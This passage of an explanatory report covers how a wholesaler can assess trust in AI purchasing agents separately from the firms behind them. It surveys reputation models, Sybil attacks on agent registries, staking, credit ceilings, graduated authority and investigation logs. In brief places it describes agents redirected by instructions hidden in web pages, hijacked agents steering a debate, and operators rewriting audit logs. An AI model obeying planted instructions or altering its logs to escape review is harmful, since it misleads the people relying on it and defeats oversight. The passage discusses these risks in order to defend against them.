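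Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt's FIRE model (2006) combines four sources of evidence about an agent: direct experience, reports from witnesses, rules about roles and relationships, and references from past partners that the agent itself supplies. A rule might be that agents owned by a certain company usually deliver what they promise. FIRE takes a weighted average in which more reliable sources count for more, so the rules lose influence as direct experience builds up. References are biased because an agent will show only its good ones.

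The wholesaler can do something similar with a simple formula. Let *m* be the starting estimate of the share of orders a new agent will get right, and let *s* be the number of real orders that this estimate is worth. After *n* orders, of which *k* were correct, the new estimate is

(*s* × *m* + *k*) / (*s* + *n*)

Suppose two new agents have each placed 20 orders and got 19 right. One started at 90% because its firm's earlier agents did well, and the other started at 50% because its firm's earlier agents did badly.

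| Starting estimate | Result if it is worth 4 orders | Result if it is worth 40 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 92% |
| 50% | 88% | 65% |

The gap between the agents shrinks to about 7 points with a weight of 4, but is still about 27 points with a weight of 40. The agents have behaved identically, so the second is rated lower only because of its firm's history. That history can reasonably inform the first few decisions, but the wholesaler should give it a small weight so that the agent's own conduct soon counts for more.

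To assess the haulage firm's new agent, the wholesaler can look at how the firm has run agents before, including whether it tested them and how quickly it fixed their faults. The firm's unpaid invoices don't show whether the agent can tell one gearbox from another. Results from other customers who use the same software are probably even better evidence than the firm's record with agents. After an update, the wholesaler can use the previous version's record as a starting estimate, giving it more weight after a small change to the prompt than after a switch to a new model.

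*KYA* takes some of its initial evidence from the agent's set-up. In its risk score, an agent gets 30 points if no human oversees it, 20 if it comes from a third party and 8 if it has been in use for less than a week. It also passes risk between related agents, so when one agent's risk rises, a direct copy gains 8 points, a copy of that copy gains 4 and the next generation gains 2. This also relies on association, but it is better justified because copies may have inherited the same fault. Passing on risk in this way would help the wholesaler if an update made several customers' agents confuse left-hand and right-hand parts.

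Judging by association can also lead the wholesaler to count one failure twice, as when it marks down a new agent because of its firm's record and then marks down the firm for having a low-rated agent. The wholesaler can avoid this by keeping its starting estimate of the agent separate from the agent's observed conduct and letting only the conduct affect the firm's record.

A low starting estimate is especially hard to correct if it stops an agent from trading. Chard and colleagues simulated three ways of choosing agents and measured how well the resulting ratings identified agents that always gave wrong answers. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the ratings miss these agents or wrongly flag others. It was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher ratings. It fell to 0.07 when they dealt only with agents above a fixed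 rating and level of confidence, because low-rated agents got no work and so no new ratings. To find out whether it has misjudged an agent, a wholesaler has to keep accepting some of that agent's orders, preferably small ones paid for in advance.

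## Preventing a principal from discarding a bad record

A firm with a low rating can rebuild it through small prepaid orders or abandon it. The haulage firm that never paid for €18,000 of gearboxes could register a new agent under a new trading name and order again next week. If the wholesaler attaches its records to agents or trading names, it will mistake the firm for a new customer.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed how people online can escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. They recount a press report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group.

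In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before, and in every round some players leave and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate all the time, because others will punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names whenever they like, a player can cheat, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer.

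The remedy is to give newcomers poor terms until they have a record, so that a cheat gains nothing by starting again. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. But it also harms honest newcomers. If the wholesaler responds to what the haulage firm did by demanding payment in advance for every new customer's first ten orders, a new garage with little cash suffers too.

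An entry fee would let the wholesaler trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out people who have little to gain from joining. A €500 fee to open an account would be trivial for the bus company but far too much for a garage that buys two filters a month. Friedman and Resnick also propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which resemble later personhood credentials and are limited to one per person in each community. These work less well for companies, because one person can set up several.

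### One party behind many names

A Sybil attack uses many new names at once, rather than one after another as in an identity reset. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers repeatedly with an identity service and then appears to be many separate parties. They add that someone could use such identities to make a coordinated trading strategy look like many independent decisions, and so evade competition rules. The haulage firm could use them to open 20 accounts, each with €1,000 of starter credit (illustrative figures), and leave all the bills unpaid.

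An attacker can also take over agents that belong to other people. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du in which a minority of agents under an attacker's control argued confidently in a debate and moved the others towards the attacker's answer. Checking who the principals are would not prevent this, because each hijacked agent has a different principal.

### When theft pays more than honest work

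In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model the decision to abandon a good reputation for a single large theft. They call the decision-maker "the agent", but whoever controls the software usually decides, so here the decision-maker is the principal.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe a reputation. The level, *F*, measures how good the ratings are. The maturity, *M*, measures how much recent evidence supports them. An agent with only three orders, all rated perfect, has a high level but a low maturity. Level and maturity together determine the volume of business, *v*, that others give the agent. Volume rises with both and is zero if either is zero.

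In each period the principal either works honestly or steals. Honest work brings in a fee, less the cost of doing the work well and of locking up any deposit, known as a stake. Theft brings in a share of the business volume, less the stake, which the thief forfeits, and the cost of starting again. If the cost of locking up the stake is proportional to its size, theft pays more in that period whenever

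[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

Suppose a small trader's agent buys parts from a wholesaler on credit for the trader to resell. The trader could sell the parts for half their price and never pay the bill.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Volume of business in one period | €10,000 |
| θ | Share of the volume that a thief can keep | 0.5 |
| f | Share of the volume that honest work earns | 0.05 |
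| κS | Stake, as a share of the volume | 0 |
| a | Cost of locking up each euro of stake for one period | 0 |
| κR | Cost of starting again after a theft | €50 or €6,000 |

Theft brings in €5,000 and honest work €500. If a new agent and trading name cost €50, theft comes out ahead by €4,450:

(0.5 − 0.05) × 10,000 − 50 = 4,450

Now suppose the wholesaler knows who the principal is, so a new agent inherits the trader's bad record. The trader would have to pay in advance for months or find worse suppliers, at a cost of perhaps €6,000. Theft is then €1,500 behind:

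(0.5 − 0.05) × 10,000 − 6,000 = −1,500

The condition leaves out the cost of good work, which is zero in this example. A thief avoids that cost, so when it is high, theft can be more profitable than good work even if the left-hand side is slightly negative.

A reset cost that deters theft at one credit limit may not deter it at a higher one. With €20,000 of credit, a customer gains €3,000 more by stealing than by trading honestly, even with a reset cost of €6,000. The wholesaler therefore can't identify a customer once, raise its credit limit every year and assume the same reset cost will still deter theft.

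### What the trader stands to lose later

The full model of Gatta and colleagues also includes the future income that follows from each choice. A euro earned in the next period is worth β euros today, where β is between 0 and 1. An honest income of €500 a period, continued indefinitely, is therefore worth 500/(1 − β), or €10,000 if β is 0.95. At that β, the trader does better to stay honest if a new identity would earn almost nothing for a long time, even though starting again costs only €50. If β is 0.8, the honest income is worth €2,500 and the trader does better to steal. The haulage firm was close to bankruptcy, so it had little future income to protect and its β was close to zero.

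A better reputation can make theft more or less tempting, because it increases both future income and the amount a thief can take now. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β). For the trader, this threshold is 0.25 when β is 0.8, so each increase in credit makes theft more attractive. When β is 0.95, the threshold is 1, and each increase gives the trader more reason to stay honest.

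In Gatta and colleagues' numerical solutions, theft was generally the best choice in fewer situations when thieves had to start from nothing than when they kept the same identity with a damaged score. This result depends on newcomers starting very low, with a level and maturity of 0.01, so it doesn't support identity resets in general. Know Your Principal starts newcomers at 50 out of 100, so an agent blocked at 14 would gain from a new identity. A score that averages past orders penalizes theft too little, because 499 good orders and one theft still give 99.8%. A wholesaler should let a proven theft cancel nearly all the credit built up from good orders, and give a new identity no better terms than the thief would get under the old one.

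These results are theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues did not fit the model to a real market. In the model, every theft has the expected consequences, but real thefts can go unnoticed, which makes them more tempting.

### Registries where a new name costs almost nothing

*ERC-8004* is an Ethereum standard for public registries where anyone can list an agent and others can publish feedback on it. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls, and the first opened in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, when the registries listed 173,473 agents.

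| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

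The count covers services that an agent's file declares, whether or not they work, although the paper's abstract calls them "live". Most other entries were placeholders. Bulk registration isn't always a sign of fraud. For example, one account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

The registry prevents only an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, and it identifies them by address, so an owner can fake a rating by putting a little money in a new wallet and posting from there. For the median agent, one extra top mark lifts the average past 90. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating, so one extreme value can greatly change an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. At least 98.7% of the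 feedback on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to whoever first funded it, and grouped reviewers who shared a funder. This evidence is indirect, since a company might fund wallets for many genuine customers. Reviewers in the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain represents only about 45 of 76 reviewers, who wrote nearly all of the chain's feedback.

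There was little money to steal. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70. The researchers did not test whether fake ratings led to losses. The registries have grown since, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities registered in blockchain-based markets by October.

The standard includes a warning that Sybil attacks remain possible and relies on other services to filter reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that such a system for rating reviewers did not yet exist. They recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each address, and grouping addresses by either a verified identity or the source of a wallet's money.

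### Buying someone else's good record

The registry's identities are transferable tokens, and the feedback stays with the token. A fraudster can therefore buy an agent with 500 good reviews instead of earning them. The registry clears the agent's payment address on transfer, but a customer who looks only at the score won't notice that the owner has changed.

In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, someone who had written an earlier Ethereum standard objected that an agent with good ratings may perform differently after it is sold. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would make the identities impossible to transfer. This restriction would block the simplest kind of sale, but an owner could still hand over the private key or sell the whole company. It would also prevent platforms such as Nookplot from registering agents and then transferring them to users.

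Friedman and Resnick cite an analysis by Tadelis in which people who can sell their names have a reason to keep a good record even when they are about to leave the market. Registries could preserve this benefit by allowing transfers and showing the date of each one beside the score, so that customers know when to reassess the principal.

### Deposits instead of names

Identifying principals costs money and reduces their privacy. Some designers of agent markets argue that it is unnecessary, and propose making misconduct unprofitable for all principals, whether or not they have been identified.

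Staking is the most direct way to stop a principal from discarding a bad record. The trader locks up money before trading and loses it after a theft. With a reset cost of €50, a stake of €4,450 cancels the one-period gain from theft. Each fake identity needs its own stake, so opening 20 accounts does not help.

But honest principals have to lock up money too. If doing so costs 4% of the stake per period, the wholesaler must ask for about €4,635, because the cost makes honest work less attractive. The trader then loses about €185 of the €500 that honest work earns. Gatta and colleagues find that larger stakes also lead honest participants to put less effort into quality. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make stealing more tempting for a high-volume trader, although under the model's assumptions it doesn't turn an honest trader into a thief. Gatta and colleagues suggest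 paying a return on the stake or accepting assets with few other uses.

Someone also has to decide when the trader forfeits the stake. That is easy if the trader simply doesn't pay a bill, but harder if the trader withholds payment because the parts were faulty. And a customer who can put down €4,635 for €10,000 of parts needs credit less.

### Ratings based on payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers from payment records alone, without reviews, stakes or identity checks. Suppose the bus company's agent already buys from supplier A, and other buyers who pay A also pay supplier B, which the bus company has never used. *Anduin* treats their payments to B as evidence in B's favour, which is stronger when more money flows along the whole chain from the bus company through A and the other buyers to B.

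B could pay itself through a thousand fake customers and lose only the transaction fees. But Anduin ignores these customers unless they also pay suppliers that the bus company already uses, and B does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker that spends *m* dollars at those suppliers cannot get a rating above *m*, however many identities it creates.

They tested the method on x402, a system through which software pays for online services. Their data covered 157 days from March to August 2026 and included 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The median payment was one cent. They calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 paid an established provider they had not used before, so the test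 covers a small and unusually active group.

| Basis of the rating | How often the buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of faking first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of faking a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers who share a supplier with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Best version of Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

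Anduin was about as accurate as counting shared customers, but cheating it cost 23 times as much. The $8,259 equals 20% of the 813 buyers' total spending. Ramji and colleagues also report 23.6% accuracy, but with a different way of weighting payments, which they did not use to calculate the cost of an attack.

An attacker who targets one buyer pays far less. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone cost $291, 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. Anduin is also no use to a buyer with no payment history, and a buyer sees no rating for a new seller until another buyer who shares a supplier with them tries it.

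The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing suppliers and has never had an honest customer. Both assumptions can fail if a supplier serves people well for six months and then starts taking money without delivering. It earned its rating honestly, and because Anduin counts payments and not outcomes, the victims' payments also count in its favour until they are too old to include. Anduin therefore makes a reputation expensive to fake but doesn't stop a principal from exploiting a real one. Gatta and colleagues model that decision.

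AgentValve comes closer to dealing with that case because it limits how much honest buyers can lose. Each participant sets a limit on its trust in others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of participants between buyer and seller has enough unused trust. A complaint from the buyer permanently uses up the trust behind that payment. If honest participants extend two links of $10 each to a group of fraudsters, the group can put at most $20 at risk, no matter how many identities it creates. Losses stayed within this limit in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

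Zhang and colleagues' scheme requires some participants whom everyone trusts from the start. Approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is trivial for a €2,200 purchase of brake pads but several times the median x402 payment.

### Matching the defence to the threat

| Defence | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching the record to a known principal | Returning under a new name, posing as many customers | Owners who hide behind new companies |
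| Poor terms for newcomers | Gaining from a fresh start | Theft by a firm with a good record |
| Stake | Theft worth no more than the stake | Larger thefts, disputes about what counts as theft |
| Anduin | Fake customers | Theft by a seller with a genuine record |
| AgentValve | Losses above a fixed limit | Losses below it |

For a one-cent purchase, the anonymous methods are the sensible choice because an identity check would cost more than the buyer could lose. But none of them lets anyone recognise a returning fraudster, who can use each new identity to try again for as much as the stake or limit allows.

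The wholesaler gives large amounts of credit to a fairly small number of firms, so it gains more from knowing who they are. Anduin would help the wholesaler less because it rates sellers and the wholesaler needs to assess buyers, though the bus company's agent could use Anduin to choose a new supplier. When the wholesaler identifies a firm, it should also record who owns and runs the firm. Otherwise the haulage firm's owners could close the company, register another and pass the identity check with a clean record.

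## Turning two assessments into permissions

The wholesaler has scored the bus company at 48 out of 100, which is neutral (40 to 74), and its purchasing agent at 34, which is risky (15 to 39). Both scores are illustrative and based on the deductions in *KYA*. The agent now orders €2,200 of brake pads on credit, and the wholesaler needs a rule that turns the two scores into a decision.

### Four ways to combine the scores

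The simplest rules are to average the two scores or to take the lower one. The wholesaler could also set a separate threshold for each party, or use the company's score to set a ceiling on credit and the agent's score to set a limit within it. The table applies each rule to the two scores, and then to the same scores swapped. The thresholds and limits are illustrative.

| Rule | Company 48, agent 34 | Company 34, agent 48 |
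|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 41, neutral: accept the order | 41, neutral: accept the order |
| Take the lower score | 34, risky: restrict | 34, risky: restrict |
| Require each party to reach 40 | The agent fails: suspend this agent | The company fails: restrict every agent it sends |
| Ceiling for the company, limit for the agent | The company keeps €5,000 of credit, but this agent can order only €250 of parts without a call to the workshop | Every agent the company sends must pay in advance |

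The right response depends on which score is low. If the agent has the low score, the wholesaler should suspend or restrict that agent and keep serving the company's staff and its other agents. If the company has the low score, a better agent won't help, so the restriction has to cover every agent the company sends. Swapping the two scores doesn't change their average or minimum, so the wholesaler can't use either to choose between these responses.

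Weighting the average doesn't solve the problem. If the company's score counts for 70% and the agent's for 30%, the two cases come out at 43.8 and 38.2, which differ. But a company at 42 with an agent at 48 also comes out at 43.8, even though both parties are neutral and neither needs to be suspended.

Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, objects to using a single score even when assessing only the agent. One agent may finish its tasks but be overconfident, while another may judge its own confidence well but often have to undo its work. These agents need different restrictions but could receive the same score.

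Separate thresholds are a form of what security engineers call criteria-based rules, in which a request must meet every condition. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide to designing networks that check every request, contrasts these with score-based rules, which add up weighted evidence. If the total is too low, the system refuses the request or grants less, for example by letting someone read a file but not change it. According to NIST, scores that take account of recent behaviour have the advantage of adapting faster than rules that administrators update by hand. The wholesaler can get this advantage and still keep its two scores separate if it updates each one as new evidence arrives.

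The weakness of a threshold is that a firm at 41 gets the same terms as a firm at 95. The wholesaler could set higher thresholds for larger orders, but the fourth rule does this more directly.

### A ceiling for the firm and a limit for the agent

Under the fourth rule, the wholesaler might use these amounts (illustrative):

| Band | Credit ceiling for the firm, shared by all its agents | Largest credit order an agent can place without a call to the firm |
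|---|---|---|
| Trusted (75 or more) | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| Neutral (40 to 74) | €5,000 | €2,500 |
| Risky (15 to 39) | None, so the firm pays in advance | €250 |
| Blocked (below 15) | No sales to the firm | No orders from this agent |

An agent can order up to its own limit or the unused part of the firm's ceiling, whichever is lower. The bus company's agent can therefore order up to €250 of parts on its own, and the wholesaler rings the workshop about the €2,200 order for brake pads. A second agent with a score of 80 would have a limit of €10,000, but the company's ceiling would restrict it to €5,000.

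This rule also uses the lower of two amounts, but the wholesaler can see which one stopped the order and choose the remedy accordingly. Calling the workshop makes up for a weak agent, because a person then checks the order, but not for a firm that won't pay.

*KYA* applies a similar principle within one organisation. An agent's action goes ahead only if it passes all three checks, which cover the user's login and role, the action itself and the user's right to use the tool. In Sato's scheme, a good score can give access to sensitive records only if the principal's mandate already includes them.

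Agents that share a credit ceiling can together exceed it if they order at the same time. Suppose two of the company's trusted agents each order €3,000 of parts at once. If the wholesaler's system checks both orders against the €5,000 ceiling before it records either, it will accept both and the company will owe €6,000. AgentValve, the payment scheme from Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by reserving trust in the same step that approves a payment. Positive or neutral feedback later releases the reservation. The wholesaler could similarly reserve credit when it accepts an order, release it when the company pays, and lower the ceiling if the company defaults.

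The amounts should also reflect how easily someone could fake a score. Xiong and colleagues found public ratings that anyone could inflate for less than a cent, and they recommend that the cost of changing a score should grow with the value that depends on it. A €10,000 limit should therefore be based on the wholesaler's own record of paid orders. A public rating might justify a small trial order, paid for in advance.

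### How an agent gains and loses authority

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "graduated authority" for limits that loosen as trust grows. Agents with low trust face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. *KYA* similarly ties oversight to its separate risk score. An agent that scores below 30 can run unattended in an isolated environment, one that scores 60 or more needs closer review, and one that scores 85 or more needs explicit approval.

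Tomašev and colleagues also vary permissions with the stakes. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent can have standing permission, based on attributes such as membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a high enough reputation score. For critical tasks, the agent gets permission only when needed and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate.

These grounds for standing permission mix the two kinds of trust. Membership of an organisation is evidence about the principal, whereas a reputation score is evidence about the agent. If either is enough for permission, a trusted firm's new agent gets it without any record of its own. That is a reasonable risk when the agent is ordering wiper blades, which the wholesaler can take back and resell, but not when it is ordering a gearbox built to order.

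Sato sets out in more detail how an agent earns authority. Software scores the agent from 0 to 1 on five questions:

- Does its stated confidence match its results?
- Does it ask for human help at the right moments?
- Does it reach its goals?
- Does it avoid decisions that it later has to reverse?
- Does it adapt when the system refuses an action?

There are three levels of authority. The software recommends moving an agent up a level only if all five scores meet their thresholds, each score rests on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the agent has had no serious failure in the past 30 days. A human must then approve the change, and operators cannot turn this requirement off.

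One low score is enough for the software to recommend a reduction. Operators can let the least urgent reductions take effect automatically, but more urgent ones must wait for a human to approve them. This seems the wrong way round. The kinds of failure that Sato treats as most serious end the agent's session, but the agent might start another at its old level before anyone reads the request for approval.

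Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers for such cases. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels the agent's active tokens, including those it has passed to other agents. This suits the wholesaler better because a temporary hold is easy to lift. Software can impose the hold at night and staff can decide in the morning whether to lower the agent's limit, so a false alarm delays an order by a few hours.

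In Sato's scheme, an agent's principal approves any increase in the agent's authority. This works well inside the bus company, where the workshop manager knows what the agent was supposed to buy. But the scheme scores only agents, so the haulage firm could approve more authority for an agent that had reached every goal the firm gave it, including buying the gearboxes that the firm never paid for. The wholesaler therefore needs someone on its own staff to approve any increase in what it will accept.

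Sato warns that even an agent with a high score may do badly in a new setting, and recommends a separate record for each kind of work. For example, twenty correct orders for wiper blades should not qualify an agent to buy gearboxes.

### Keeping verified identity apart from conduct

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes two separate assessments of each agent under AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents' network traffic. The agent's tier reflects how strongly someone has verified its identity, and its score, from 0 to 1, reflects its behaviour. These are not quite the two assessments that the wholesaler needs.

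| Tier | Identity check | What the agent is eligible to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passed, for example by proving control of a web domain | Everything the protocol allows, including payments and delegation |
| 2 | None, the agent only claims to belong to an organisation | Look up documents and information, unless it has an additional certificate |
| 3 | None | Development and testing only |

Hood insists on keeping the tier and the score separate. A well-identified Tier 1 agent may score 0.30 because it behaves badly, while a Tier 2 agent may score 0.85. The tier limits what an agent can be allowed to do, so the Tier 2 agent cannot make payments without the certificate, however well it behaves. Within that limit, each relying party decides what a given score permits.

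This resembles the wholesaler's fourth rule, but neither the tier nor the score measures the principal's conduct. The haulage firm controls its own web domain, so its agent could qualify for Tier 1 and then earn a high score by ordering the right gearboxes. Hood invites credit agencies such as Experian to start scoring agents, but the wholesaler would still need a credit report on the firm, perhaps from the same agency.

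One of the score's suggested inputs is the strength of the agent's identity check, so an agent could raise its score by passing a better check without behaving any better. Hood advises issuers against simple averages, because a very low result on identity should outweigh good results elsewhere. Issuers can also publish the inputs separately. A wholesaler that already uses the tier as a ceiling should look at the input for past behaviour and ignore the one for identity, or it will count the identity check twice.

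The recommendations on timing are inconsistent. Hood suggests that a relying party should accept a score for a purchase only if the score is no more than 30 seconds old, but asks issuers to update such scores only every five minutes. An issuer that updated no more often than that would have a fresh enough score 10% of the time. For a customer that orders parts twice a week, a daily score would be enough.

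Neither proposal is an adopted standard. The IETF lists both Sato's document and Hood's as individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless the author renews them. Hood describes the AGTP document as an early working draft in which the method for calculating scores is still a placeholder.

### Limits that don't depend on trust

Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, relies less on judging who is trustworthy. It recommends checking any credentials an agent has, but also limiting the action itself through measures such as a spending cap, a fresh request for the person to confirm, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

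Such limits work even when an agent uses a customer's ordinary login and the service can't tell whether a human is clicking. They also work when an attacker has just hijacked an agent with an excellent record. Zhang and colleagues add that a reputation score does not by itself limit how much a buyer can lose by relying on it.

On this view, the wholesaler could do without trust scores. It could cap every order at, say, €500, phone the customer about anything larger and accept returns.

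The wholesaler should start with limits of this kind. Before scoring anyone, it should decide how much it can afford to lose on one order and to one firm, and no score should raise those limits. It should also apply these limits to orders that people seem to have typed, since some of those will come from undeclared agents.

However, applying the same limits to everyone takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the wholesaler receives 300 orders above €500 a week and each confirmation call takes five minutes. Calling about all of them takes 25 hours. If only 30 of the orders come from agents with low scores, calling about just those takes two and a half hours. Customers who receive fewer calls are also more likely to think before they say yes.

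Some risks also depend on who the customer is. A call does not protect the wholesaler against the haulage firm, and a right to take goods back is little use once the firm has resold them. The wholesaler could demand payment in advance from everyone, but honest garages that need credit would buy elsewhere. Assessing each firm lets it offer credit to some customers and refuse it to others.

The wholesaler can also compare each order with the customer's usual pattern, which requires an order history but no assessment of anyone's trustworthiness. NIST gives the example of a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the clerk opened 100, a system that checks each request separately would not detect anything unusual, because the clerk is allowed to see each one. A system that uses records of the clerk's past activity could raise an alert. Similarly, the wholesaler could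 hold an order for 400 sets of brake pads from a company that normally buys 40, even if both the company and its agent have high scores.

### Signs of a wrong rule

An auditor can often tell which rule a wholesaler uses, and what is wrong with it, from the orders it accepts and refuses.

If the wholesaler averages the scores, new agents from good firms will place large orders before anyone has tested the agents. A firm's perfect score of 100 and a new agent's starting score of 50 average to 75, which is in the trusted band. The auditor can look for large first orders from new agents and check how many ended in returns.

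Taking the lowest score on an account causes the opposite problem. Suppose a firm scores 90 and has five agents, four scoring 80 and one scoring 10. The account then scores 10, and the wholesaler blocks all of it because of one faulty agent. The records will show refused orders from a firm that has paid every invoice, and perhaps staff repeatedly overriding the refusals.

Separate thresholds can shut out newcomers. If every agent must score 60 and new ones start at 50, some will go months without completing an order. The ceiling rule avoids this as long as the lowest limit allows some small orders.

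The ceiling rule can also go wrong if the wholesaler's software counts every order above an agent's limit as misconduct. With a score of 34, the bus company's agent has a limit of €250, but the workshop still needs its usual €2,200 orders of brake pads. If the software logs each of these orders as a blocked action, the agent loses two points every time. After ten orders, which takes five weeks at two orders a week, its score is 14 (ignoring any recovery over time) and the wholesaler blocks it completely, although it has only done what its principal asked.

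*KYA* guards against this kind of loop by keeping its count of an agent's recent misconduct out of decisions about individual actions. A wholesaler that wants scores to affect limits can't do that, but it can stop deducting points for orders that it held only because it had lowered the limit. An auditor who finds an agent's score falling steadily should check whether the agent's behaviour has changed or only its limit.

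NIST expects any such system to need a tuning period after it starts, when badly set rules refuse legitimate requests. The wholesaler can find some of these mistakes in advance by running a new rule on last year's orders, using the scores each party would have had at the time. It should count the good orders the rule would have refused and the bad ones it would have accepted, and note each time whether the firm's score or the agent's decided the result. If most of the wrongly refused orders came from well-tested agents of firms with low scores, the wholesaler should change the firms' ceilings and leave the agents' limits unchanged.

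## Finding out whose failure caused a harm

If the wholesaler lowers a firm's credit ceiling because the firm's agent misread a catalogue, it punishes the firm without fixing the agent's fault. It therefore has to find out who or what caused a failed order before it changes anyone's score. The same wrong delivery can result from a manager's typing mistake, an agent's misreading, a doctored web page or a software update, and sometimes from two of these at once.

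### Six questions for an investigator

| Question | Answer that indicates a failure | Whose record changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the principal instruct? | The instruction itself asked for the wrong or harmful thing | The principal's |
| 2. Was the action within the delegation? | The agent went beyond its limits | The agent's, and that of whoever should have enforced the limit |
| 3. Did the agent depart from the instruction? | It did something else, or read the words in a way no sensible employee would | The agent's |
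| 4. Did outside content redirect the agent? | A web page, file or message changed what the agent did | The agent's, for weak resistance, and that of whoever planted the content |
| 5. Did the principal or operator ignore warnings or set the agent up badly? | Someone had reason to act and did nothing, or chose unsafe settings | The principal's, the operator's or both |
| 6. Was there a defect the developer should have caught? | Reasonable testing would have found it | The developer's, and the estimate for every agent on that version |

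The instruction comes first because the investigator needs it to judge everything the agent did. The second question is usually quick to answer, since the wholesaler already holds the token that sets out the agent's limits. The question about outside content comes after the one about departures because such content can explain why an agent departed from its instruction. A developer's defect comes last because it often shows only when several customers have the same problem.

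The investigator should ask all six questions even if an early answer reveals a failure. Suppose the bus company's agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page and buys overpriced pads after the workshop ignored two emails about similar orders. The agent was easy to mislead and the company supervised it badly, so both records should change.

For each failure, the investigator can ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. If the workshop had answered the emails, it would have stopped the agent in time. The harm would also have been avoided if the agent had ignored the hidden instructions, so both failures count as causes. The test gives the wrong answer when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm, because the harm would still have happened if only one of them had been avoided. In that case the investigator should count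 both as causes.

The wholesaler shouldn't divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties, because its two scores predict different things. A firm that ignores warnings is just as worrying when the software is also defective.

If the wholesaler's own catalogue lists rear brake pads under the number for front pads, the wholesaler is at fault and no customer's record should change. Since the wholesaler's staff run the investigation, customers need to be able to see the evidence and dispute the finding.

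### The logs an investigation needs

*KYA* keeps seven kinds of evidence about an agent's work: prompts, responses, tool calls, tool results, messages between agents, people's approval decisions, and system messages. Someone investigating a failed order would need most of these, along with the token and a record of software versions.

| Log | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|
| The instruction in its original words, and who gave it | Whether the principal or the agent made the mistake |
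| The token and its limits at the time | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Tool calls and results, including the pages the agent read | Whether the agent misread good information or relied on bad information |
| Messages between agents | Which agent introduced the error |
| Warnings, approvals and replies | Whether anyone knew of the problem and could have stopped it |
| Versions of the model, standing instructions and settings | Whether an update caused the fault |

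The wholesaler holds only the order, the token and its own correspondence. The bus company or the purchasing-service firm has the rest of the records, and may be reluctant to share them once a dispute has begun. The wholesaler should therefore ask for access to the relevant logs when a customer opens an account. The operator also has to save each web page as the agent saw it, because its owner may change it before anyone investigates.

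If the logs are missing, the wholesaler should record the cause as unknown and leave both scores unchanged. It can still lower its limits for orders that nobody can explain. If a firm repeatedly can't produce logs, that is evidence about how it supervises its agents.

An operator under suspicion might edit its logs. *KYA* makes this harder by giving each entry a code, which the software computes from the entry's contents, the previous entry's code and a secret key. If someone without the key alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. But the operator holds the key, so it could rewrite the history and recompute every code. The paper states that its first version relies on trusting the operator and describes outside notarisation as an upgrade. More simply, the operator could send the latest code with each order. It could not then change earlier entries without contradicting a code the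 wholesaler already has.

### One wrong order with two possible causes

On Wednesday the bus company receives 40 sets of rear brake pads, but it needed front pads. The pads cost €2,200, and returning them costs €180 (illustrative figures). The wholesaler's records show a valid token and an order for brake parts within the weekly cap.

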